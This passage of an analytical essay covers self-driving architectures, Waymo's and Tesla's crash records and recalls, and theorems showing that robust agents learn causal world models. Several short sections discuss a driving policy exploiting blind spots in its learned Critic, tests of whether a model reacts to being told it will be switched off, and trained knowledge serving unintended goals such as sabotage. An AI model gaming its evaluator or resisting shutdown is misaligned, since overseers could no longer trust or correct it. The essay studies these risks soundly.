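The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils these "teachers" into smaller "students". Copying a teacher can work better than copying recorded drivers because a teacher can assign probabilities to several possible actions. If a recorded driver waited behind a stalled bus, a teacher might give waiting a probability of 0.6, passing slowly 0.35 and turning round 0.05. A student that learns all three figures also learns which alternatives were reasonable. Waymo doesn't specify which form of distillation it uses, but says the onboard system has the same overall structure as the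 large one.

Waymo then trains the driver in a simulator. Other simulated cars react to what the driver does, so the simulator needs a world model in the strict sense. A separate learned model, the *Critic*, scores the driving for safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort, and reinforcement learning adjusts the driver to raise these scores. The Critic also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates a better response to each case, trains the driver on it, and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it.

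Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because Waymo adapts the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned that a loose cable may be live, the simulator may show cars crossing one safely, and the Critic may rate this as good driving. Real trips can expose such a mistake, but only after a car has encountered a loose cable.

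The validation layer also relies on some signals from the world decoder, although Waymo calls the layer separate. If the decoder misses an object, the validation layer may miss it too. Validation should work better when the system has perceived the scene correctly but proposed a bad path.

### A burning car beside a clear lane

Waymo's example of a novel scene is a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, with enough free space to drive past. The sensor fusion encoder can correctly detect a stationary vehicle and an empty lane beside it, and a system with only this information might reasonably take the empty lane.

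A person would hesitate near a burning vehicle, because fires spread, tyres and fuel tanks can burst, smoke hides people, and fire engines will need the space. Few of these facts appear in driving records, but they are common in the text and images used to train general models. *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, shows a general model responding to a street photograph of an overturned car. The model recommends slowing down, watching for instructions from the emergency workers, and finding another route if possible.

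In Waymo's account, the driving VLM recognises that the fire matters and sends a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the VLM passing learned numbers to the decoder and producing written reasons. The decoder, rather than the VLM, has to turn the signal into a path, and the validation layer has to accept that path.

The VLM's slowness matters little here. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres a second, so if smoke is visible from 150 metres, the system has more than 13 seconds to respond. Even if the VLM took a full second, the car would travel only 11 metres. If a child ran out 15 metres ahead, the same delay would use up most of the distance, so the fast encoder has to handle that case without the VLM.

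The validation layer might not protect the car if the VLM failed, because driving down an empty lane past a fire needn't break a traffic law or put the car on course to hit anything. In this example, general knowledge adds something the other parts probably would not. But the VLM's signal helps only if the decoder gives it enough weight. Waymo's car on the flooded road had detected the water and still drove on.

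Engineers could also train a fire detector and add a rule against passing burning vehicles. That would solve this case with less effort, but it wouldn't help with a leaking chemical tanker or a fallen power line. A general model might handle all three, and covering many rare events with one model would make Koopman's long list of them manageable. Waymo says its system can handle the burning car but doesn't report how often it succeeds.

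Some mistaken hints do more harm than others. If the VLM mistakes steam from a manhole for smoke, the passenger arrives a few minutes late. A police officer waving the car through a red light is a harder case, because the hint supports doing something that traffic law normally forbids. The validation layer can't enforce every red light, since that would block the correct action, or accept every hint, since it would then check nothing, so it needs some understanding of the scene. Waymo says that the layer is AI-based and uses reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", which makes it much more complicated than the simple checker Koopman recommended.

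### Waymo against pure end-to-end driving

Waymo's August post in part criticized systems that turn camera images directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't start over when that happens. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

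Rare faults matter more as a fleet drives more. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, a fault that occurs once in ten million miles will appear about every two and a half weeks. A test fleet driving 100,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a century. A small company could therefore honestly report excellent results for a system that Waymo would reject. But neither the interview nor the post includes results from Waymo's trials of pure end-to-end driving. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with its long head start.

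Tesla's case for end-to-end AI rests on judgements that are hard to write down. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy describes a car that can either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network can learn human values from human driving. In a post reproduced by qwagrox, he also argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. If a perception module outputs only "puddle, two metres wide", the planner lacks information about the puddle's depth and the pedestrian who would be splashed.

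The stop sign example fits this argument poorly. If nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, a system trained on human driving learns what people do in a hurry, which may differ from what they would approve of. A check against traffic law would catch that habit, and Tesla would have to remove it through training, but no traffic law covers how a car should treat the puddle.

Kendall thinks that combining rules with a learned system can produce "the worst of both worlds". He also considers it naive to think engineers could trace every decision a complex machine makes to a single cause. But he agrees that more data alone won't eliminate hallucinations, and that the architecture has to be safe. Wayve's 2026 funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, describes a "safety-by-design architecture" and commercial robotaxi trials with Uber.

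Tesla and Waymo therefore differ less than their slogans suggest. Waymo also trains its main model end to end, with corrections passing from the final path back to the sensors. It adds intermediate outputs that people and software can inspect, a separate check on the result, and more kinds of sensor. Tesla's car relies on eight cameras and has no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. If a Tesla performs worse in fog, the cause could be its reliance on cameras rather than its end-to-end training.

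Both camps now use large general models, though "general" can mean different things. Waymo's VLM draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world. Wayve wants one model that can drive many kinds of vehicle in many countries, and it was giving press demonstrations with Nissan in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Tesla is adapting its driving model to its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to the event listing for *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), and NVIDIA (2026) has applied Alpamayo to robot navigation. Tesla hasn't made clear whether its car contains a model trained on general text, so its success would be weaker evidence than Waymo's that driving benefits from knowing about things like fire.

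### How goal-directed such a car is

Thirumalai has described Waymo's work as building "autonomous agents". A car that turns round when it encounters a fire adapts its behaviour to reach an address, but it scores low on most of the four features that make goal-directedness dangerous.

EMMA plans only five seconds ahead and Alpamayo about six, while separate navigation software chooses the route. Training could still teach longer-term habits. For example, if the Critic scores whole simulated trips, a network may learn to change lanes early for a turn well beyond the path it is planning.

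These systems also have a small range of actions. Alpamayo outputs its path as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature. A bad path can kill someone, but the system can't use this output to send an email, copy the software or buy computing power. Waymo's car can also change its route and contact remote staff, so its range is slightly wider.

The third feature, a model of itself and its overseers, is harder to judge. The car predicts what pedestrians and other drivers will do, and driving rarely rewards predictions about engineers or regulators. But a model built on Gemini has probably learned a good deal about both from text, and nobody has shown that training it to drive removes this knowledge. Reinforcement learning also rewards the driver for adapting to one overseer, the Critic. If the Critic tends to overlook cars that pass too close to cyclists, training may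 produce a driver that passes too close, even if the driver has no model of the Critic. Vanhoucke's slides use the word "misalignment" for a similar fault, in which a model trained on an incomplete objective drives badly or dangerously.

Finally, the car appears to have no goals that outlast the trip. Its driving behavior carries over from one trip to the next, but nothing in the published designs gives it an objective concerning future passengers. Waymo does pursue better driving from month to month through its development process, in which people decide what to release.

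Even within a trip, it is often unclear whether a car is choosing actions for their effects. EMMA can generate up to 24 possible paths, but it picks the one closest on average to the others, without comparing their results. Wayve's car looks more like a planner when it edges forward at a blind turn until it can see. Kendall attributes this to training with a world model, but human drivers also edge forward, so the car might have copied them. Engineers could test this by placing the car where edging forward wouldn't improve its view. If it edged forward only when that revealed more of the road, it would be acting to get information.

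These cars are therefore fairly good evidence that developers can add broad knowledge to a system without giving it lasting goals. Much of that judgement depends on what companies say about their own products. Waymo is the only source for what its VLM, decoder and validation layer each do, and it hasn't published the onboard system's planning horizon or the exact rewards used in training. Public information about Tesla's and Wayve's designs comes mostly from talks and interviews. Outsiders can examine Alpamayo more closely because NVIDIA has released the trained models. They can confirm its inputs and outputs, and could test whether telling it that an engineer is about to switch it off changes its output.

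## 2023–2026: the safety record on the road

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The taxi then dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent later found that a side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never tracked them as part of a person.

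Pulling over is a common fallback and is sensible after most minor crashes, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. In this case, the car only had to stay where it was. Working that out required no broad knowledge, only a record that the car had just hit someone and that she had not reappeared elsewhere.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled the software in 950 of them. Its chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later. A California Assembly briefing lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

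Earlier in 2023, Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Those figures may well have been right. A car can crash less often than human drivers and still respond to a rare event in a way hardly any person would.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo has driven much further than Cruise did. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* puts the distance at 271 million miles, in five cities, and gives reductions of 93 per cent for crashes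 with pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists.

The word "comparable" matters a great deal, because people crash far more often per mile on busy city streets than on quiet ones. Waymo's published method uses police reports and traffic counts to estimate how often people crash in the places where its cars drive. If the fleet drives mᵢ miles in area i, and human-driven cars there have hᵢ injury crashes per mile, then

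expected crashes = Σ mᵢ · hᵢ,

and the reduction is 1 − (actual crashes ÷ expected crashes). Suppose a fleet drives 9 million miles downtown, where people have five injury crashes per million miles, and 1 million in the suburbs, where they have two. Human drivers would be expected to have 47 crashes over the same miles. If the fleet has ten, the reduction is 79 per cent. Someone who used a plain average of the two human rates would expect only 35 crashes and calculate a reduction of 71 per cent.

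We can also estimate crash rates from the published totals. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185, or roughly 3.8 per million miles for people and 0.7 for Waymo. Waymo's total includes crashes that other drivers caused, such as by rear-ending a stopped robotaxi.

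Waymo's published research raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that the police never hear of. Carscoops cites estimates that these make up about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and about 32 per cent of those that injure someone, while robotaxi companies must report even minor bumps. It concludes that Waymo's cars are probably even safer than the figures indicate, but that would follow only if Waymo had compared its crashes with the raw police totals.

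The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the one for all injuries, because serious crashes are much rarer. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes, a 95 per cent reduction leaves three, and two more would lower the reduction to 92 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has now driven about that far, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a row of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, waiting at a San Francisco traffic light. Waymo was plainly not to blame for that crash, but the simple calculation no longer applies because it assumes no deaths at all.

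### An outside check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. It compared 50 million miles that Waymo drove between 2021 and 2024 in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower overall, 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries and 85 per cent lower for crashes involving no other vehicle.

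The IIHS's injury result is very close to Waymo's own. The institute's analysis is independent, but the data come from crash reports that companies have to file. The researchers also had to judge which crashes were serious enough to compare. They thought that only 22 per cent of the 736 reported crashes involving Waymo's vehicles in those years were of a kind that would normally lead to a police report.

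The results varied widely from city to city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, which makes its figure very uncertain. For example, if human drivers would have had four crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars also had four, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the human rate to two and a half times it. The Austin result therefore doesn't show whether the cars drive well or badly there.

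Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that many of the 270 million miles were driven by systems that no longer exist, much the same point Koopman had made about software updates. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they get into difficulty, so the figures reflect the combined performance of cars and people. The miles were mostly on city streets, since Waymo only began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

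Even with these caveats, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is strong. If the estimate of the human injury rate were double the true rate, the 82 per cent reduction would still be 64 per cent.

### Tesla's two records

Tesla has separate safety records for cars that their owners must supervise and for robotaxis that drive alone. For the supervised cars, Tesla must report to the regulator NHTSA any crash in which its driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), it reported 236 for July 2026, up from 135 in March and the most in any month. Four of the 236 crashes killed seven people in total. In one, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to give way to an oncoming motorcycle. Tesla confirmed that the system was on in all four crashes, but it blacked out the crash descriptions, the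 software versions and whether the system was designed for those roads.

A left turn across oncoming traffic is routine, so that crash is not a long-tail case. But calculating a failure rate from these reports requires knowing how many miles customers drove that month with the system on. A person was also supposed to be watching each time. The total includes mistakes that drivers failed to correct and leaves out those they caught, so it is a poor measure of how the software would do alone.

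Tesla's driverless record has the opposite problem, because it contains no reported failures. In July 2026 the company's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such incidents is 3 ÷ 380,000, or about one per 127,000 miles.

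That limit is too loose to be very useful. Tesla hasn't said what counts as "notable", but if it means that someone was hurt, human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates would have about 1.4 such crashes in 380,000 miles (3.8 per million miles × 0.38 million). A fleet that drove exactly as well as they do would therefore have about a 24 per cent chance, e^(−1.4), of reporting the same clean record. Tesla would need nearly 800,000 miles without an injury to rule out the human rate with 95 per cent confidence.

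### Buses, blackouts and water

Waymo's cars handled school buses worse than these averages would lead anyone to expect. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation and reasoned that, if the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, this was probably not the first such incident.

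Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault.

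Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software correction in every affected car. Austin ISD, the school district of Austin, Texas, wrote that it had recorded 19 violations by then since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update, and in one of those a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may have been waiting for the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the total reached 24 in January and that the latest violation was only days old, which a wait for the update can't explain.

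In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of came after the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that human motorists also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year, usually because they are impatient or not looking.

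A Waymo car running the same software did rather well near another school, where it needed fast reactions more than understanding. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car hit the child, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver, but the braking fits Waymo's crash statistics for pedestrians.

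A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in both Waymo's cars and the remote support they relied on. A fire at a substation left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. When many cars sent requests at once, the replies came late, and cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

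This can happen quickly. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally get 40, nobody waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after 20 minutes a car that asks for help waits ten minutes. A blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at once, so the usual argument for relying on staff, that cars rarely need them, holds only for the average day. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages, so that they could cross dark junctions with less help.

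After one of its cars slowed for deep water but drove on, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in spring 2026, according to its report to NHTSA. Waymo imposed flood restrictions the same day through weather controls and map changes, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

### Closed lanes

Construction zones on freeways have caused Waymo the most trouble. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a zone where work was planned. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars better at noticing closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

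Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled the software of 3,871 cars. According to its report to NHTSA, the new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had strayed into a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June according to the report, while Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

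The remedy worked only briefly. Rivers reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. At about the same time, another car met a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

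On 11 November the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. By 17 November Waymo had stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. To get its permission back, it must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

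On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet. The first concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, a fault for which Waymo had no lasting remedy when it announced the recall. The second concerns cars that might stop for a police officer's hand signal and then fail to remain stopped, according to the official description in 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second fault on 6 November.

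### Why the averages miss this

The closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the figures for injury crashes. But eleven entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry has a probability c of causing a collision, the chance of eleven entries without one is (1 − c)¹¹, which falls to 5 per cent only when c reaches about 0.24. The record is therefore compatible with a collision risk per entry anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in four.

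The DMV's order and Waymo's statistics don't contradict each other, because even a serious danger of this kind could have little effect on the overall crash rate. Eleven incidents in 40 days is a rate of about 100 a year. If one in 50 injured a worker, that would add two injury crashes a year. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year at Waymo's average rate already has about 140, so its reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82 per cent. But the two extra crashes would injure workers on foot beside a freeway, in a place they have been told is closed to traffic.

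The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars in one day in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, those behind it are likely to do the same. Drexler's argument that a given car has only a 1/N chance of being the first to make a mistake assumes that engineers correct the mistake before the other cars reach the same spot, which they evidently had no time to do on 18 May.

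### Knowledge, speed and action

These failures may not show that the cars lack general knowledge. Waymo has said that its system includes a vision-language model built on Gemini, and such models are trained on a good deal of material about school buses, floods and road works. A car with such a model on board could still go wrong in at least three ways. The model may lack the relevant knowledge after Waymo has shrunk it to fit in a car, it may produce the right answer too late, or its answer may come in time but have too little influence on the car's path.

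The model's slowness explains the least. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so the model has nearly seven seconds to process a sign that is legible from 200 metres. Even if it took longer and the car entered a closed lane, it should then have detected the mistake and looked for a way out, but Waymo's recall describes cars that kept driving in the closed lane. The cars at the school buses were stationary or nearly so, and a traffic break is meant to slow traffic down.

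Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation in some scenes than in others. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs, although general models read signs well. When Hogan moved to California, he had never heard of a traffic break, but he saw police cars swerving ahead of him with their lights on and stayed behind them because he knew roughly why police do such things. Advocates of broad training hope a car will have this kind of general understanding. The onboard model may never have had it, or may have lost it in distillation, where rarely used knowledge is the easiest to lose.

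A weak link between understanding and action is the explanation that best fits the school bus incidents. The car had stopped, so some part of the system had responded correctly to the bus. Another part then calculated that the car was in the way, and this calculation overrode the first response. Waymo's correction changed which of the two takes priority and didn't add any facts about buses.

In the flood, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because the car would behave the same way under either. Suppose the software estimates a probability q that the water is impassable, and that driving into impassable water is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily on a fast road. The car should then stop whenever q is above about 2 per cent. If the software puts q at 1 per cent when the true figure is 30, the car will wrongly drive on because the software lacks knowledge about water. The car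 will also wrongly drive on if the software correctly puts q at 30 per cent but treats the two errors as equally bad, which is a fault in how it uses the estimate.

The hand signals fit none of the three very well. In the collision that led to that recall, the car interpreted the officer's signal correctly and obeyed it in good time, but once the officer was out of sight, it behaved as though the instruction no longer applied. Similarly, Cruise's car stopped for a woman it had hit, then moved off once its software had lost track of her, and Uber's software in Tempe kept losing a pedestrian's past positions. Small children learn that things still exist when they are hidden, and a system that has to predict what will happen next must account for this too. These cases are therefore better evidence that reliable driving requires a good world model than that it requires wide knowledge.

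Waymo could settle much of this by replaying its recordings. If the vision-language model's output for the Phoenix ramps contains nothing about a closure, the knowledge was missing. If the closure appears only after the car has passed the sign, the model was too slow. If it appears in time, the fault lies in the part of the system that turned that output into a path. The recall reports don't mention the model's part in any of these incidents, so outsiders have to infer the cause from what the cars did and how Waymo corrected them.

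Waymo's June update was meant to improve how its cars recognised construction zones, but by October they were driving into closed lanes again. A person recognises a closed lane whether it is marked by cones, barrels, a flashing arrow or a parked lorry, but for the software these may be dozens of different situations, each needing its own examples. If so, Waymo's cars are closer to Koopman's second imaginary car, whose surprises hardly ever repeat. The problem may also have returned for a simpler reason, such as a flaw in the update or more driving on freeways at night. Waymo hasn't published the mileage that would help to distinguish between these explanations.

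More determined planning would not obviously have prevented any of these incidents. When the car behind the traffic break met an obstacle, it looked for a way round and tried the shoulder, which is roughly what Soares expects of a system that is good at reaching outcomes. It failed because it responded to an instruction to stay back as if it were a slow vehicle to overtake. Nothing suggests that its software represented the police as people with authority over it, or had any goal beyond getting down the road.

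## 2024–2026: proofs about what a robust agent must know

A self-driving car that loses track of a police officer once the officer is out of sight seems to lack a good world model. But no list of such failures can show that every reliable driver needs one, because a different design might succeed without it. Showing that would take a proof, and researchers have been looking for one for more than fifty years.

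### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that holds an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a greenhouse at 20°C in changing weather. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that designing a regulator requires a model of the system, which engineers had treated as optional. By their theorem, any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

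Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and the heater can run at full power, half power or not at all. The best regulator runs it at full power in cold weather, at half power in mild weather and not at all in hot weather. This one-to-one matching of settings to weather is the model in the theorem's sense. But the regulator can't forecast tomorrow's weather and has no information about what full power would do on a hot day.

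The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the requirement that the regulator be simple. If two settings were equally good on cold days, a regulator could choose between them at random and be just as successful. The theorem excludes that regulator as needlessly complicated, which leaves one that always gives the same response to the same conditions. The response may even be the same in all conditions. In a deep cellar where half power always produces 20°C, the best regulator leaves the heater on half power permanently. The alignment researcher John Wentworth discussed this weakness in 2021, and Richens and colleagues agree that a fixed response is not meaningful evidence of a model. By the theorem's standard, even the imaginary car with a catalogue of fifty thousand fixed responses would contain a model of the street, although it predicts nothing.

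Success in the theorem also means only that the outcome is predictable. A heater that held the greenhouse at exactly 60°C would be fully successful by this definition, even though it would kill every plant.

### One task under many changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved something much closer to the slogan. Their theorem is about a system that keeps doing one task well when its environment changes, which is roughly what we want from a driverless car.

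They describe the environment as a set of variables, some of which affect others. Each variable vᵢ has a probability that depends only on its direct causes, written paᵢ, and multiplying these gives the probability of a complete situation:

P(v₁, …, vₘ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

If someone sets a variable by hand, we drop its factor from the product and leave the others unchanged. For example, pumping out a flooded dip in the road changes the depth of the water but not the weather that filled it.

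The theorem covers *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. The rule might fix the variable at one value, shift it by a set amount or reverse it. Random mixtures of these changes count too, as do changes that hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. After every change, it must satisfy a *regret bound*:

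agent's expected score ≥ best possible expected score − δ

Richens and Everitt proved that the decisions of any such agent contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The model becomes exact as δ falls to zero. Being told about each change makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that had to detect the changes itself would need to know at least as much.

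The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose a car reaches a dip with water in it and must either drive on or stop. Driving on scores 1 if the water is shallow and −9 if it is deep, and stopping always scores 0. After heavy rain the water is deep with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know that figure can work it out from the car's choices:

1. Set the rain to heavy. Driving on now has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2, so the car stops.
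2. Find a change that reverses the choice. If a pump keeps the water shallow, driving on scores 1, so the car drives on.
3. Mix the two, with heavy rain having probability q and the pump having probability 1 − q. Driving on has an expected score of −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q, so the car switches from driving on to stopping when q passes 1/3.
4. Write p for the unknown probability of deep water. The expected score in the mixture is then 1 − 10pq, which is zero at the switch. So p = 1/(10q), and a switch at q = 1/3 gives p = 0.3.

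Repeating this with the rain set to light might give p = 0.02. Since changing the rain changes the probability of deep water, rain must affect depth. The observer can then stop setting the rain and measure the overall probability of deep water. If it is 0.076, heavy rain must occur 20 per cent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the things that affect the score directly to the things that affect those.

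An imperfect car may switch a little early or late. If δ is 0.1, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37, and the observer's estimate of p will lie between 0.27 and 0.33. Richens and Everitt tried a version of the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when they let the agent's regret reach 30 per cent of the difference in value between its two options, the procedure found the right causal structure about 90 per cent of the time, whereas guessing the direction would be right half the time.

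The observer has to know the scores, because a different p with different scores could produce the same switch. Waymo's car on the flooded road raised the same ambiguity.

The theorem also gives a general reason for the failures that de Haan and colleagues found in imitation learning. Their recordings of the dashboard light fit "the light causes braking" and "braking causes the light" equally well. A car that still brakes properly after someone disconnects the light must have learned which causes which. Its training therefore has to provide that information another way, through experiments, varied conditions or assumptions that engineers build in.

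### What the agent can ignore

This theorem covers a single task, and it requires the agent to have a causal model only of the variables that affect that task's outcome. Some of these are variables the agent can't see. Black ice affects whether a car crashes, so a car that stays reliable when ice becomes more common must have some information about ice. Others are clues that affect the outcome only because the agent uses them, as when a car uses the brake lights of the car in front to detect danger further ahead. A perfectly robust car needs no information about what the driver in front is listening to, because that probably doesn't affect the outcome.

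In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor assesses how ill patients are, then moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't try out random decisions on the new patients, so doing well there requires knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem doesn't show that the doctor must know about things unrelated to this task, such as flooded roads.

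On a street, however, many things affect the outcome. The result of a football match changes how many people are in the road afterwards and how carefully they cross. A school holiday or a burst pipe can do the same. An imperfect agent's model may omit links whose effect is small compared with δ, so a car's model could leave out football results unless we demanded almost perfect performance. A more reliable car has to account for more of these weak influences.

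The theorem does not apply to a few finely balanced environments. For instance, a variable might make journey times more erratic without changing their average. A car that optimizes only for the average has no reason to respond to that variable, so nobody can detect the variable from the car's choices.

### The same knowledge for other goals

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse. Given a causal model that includes the common causes of its variables, we can calculate the best policy for any goal that depends on those variables, without collecting new data. If the model's probabilities are wrong by a small amount ε, the resulting regret is roughly proportional to ε.

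A towing company could therefore use what the car has learned about the dip. Suppose sending a truck there costs 1 and earns 5 if the water is deep. The company should then send a truck when the probability of deep water exceeds 0.2, which it does after heavy rain (0.3) but not after light rain (0.02). A council deciding when to close the road needs the same two probabilities, as does a saboteur choosing the best day to remove the warning sign.

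Agents rewarded across many environments have to learn a causal model to do well, and that model would also support tasks they were never trained on. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how general competence arises from narrow training. It also matters for alignment risk, because training a system for one purpose can give it knowledge that serves a very different one.

But the theorem guarantees only that someone with the model could work out these other policies. It doesn't guarantee that the car's software could do so, or that anything would prompt it to try. The model also helps only with goals that depend on the variables it covers, so a model of rain and puddles wouldn't help a system deceive an engineer. A robotaxi's model would help with more goals, because the outcome of a drive depends partly on how police officers, passengers and remote staff behave.

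### Many goals in one environment

In 2025 Richens and colleagues studied the opposite case, an agent that works in a single unchanging environment but must achieve many goals. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem requires that, for every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

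Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and P̂ an estimate that an observer obtains from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues proved that the observer can always find an estimate satisfying

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

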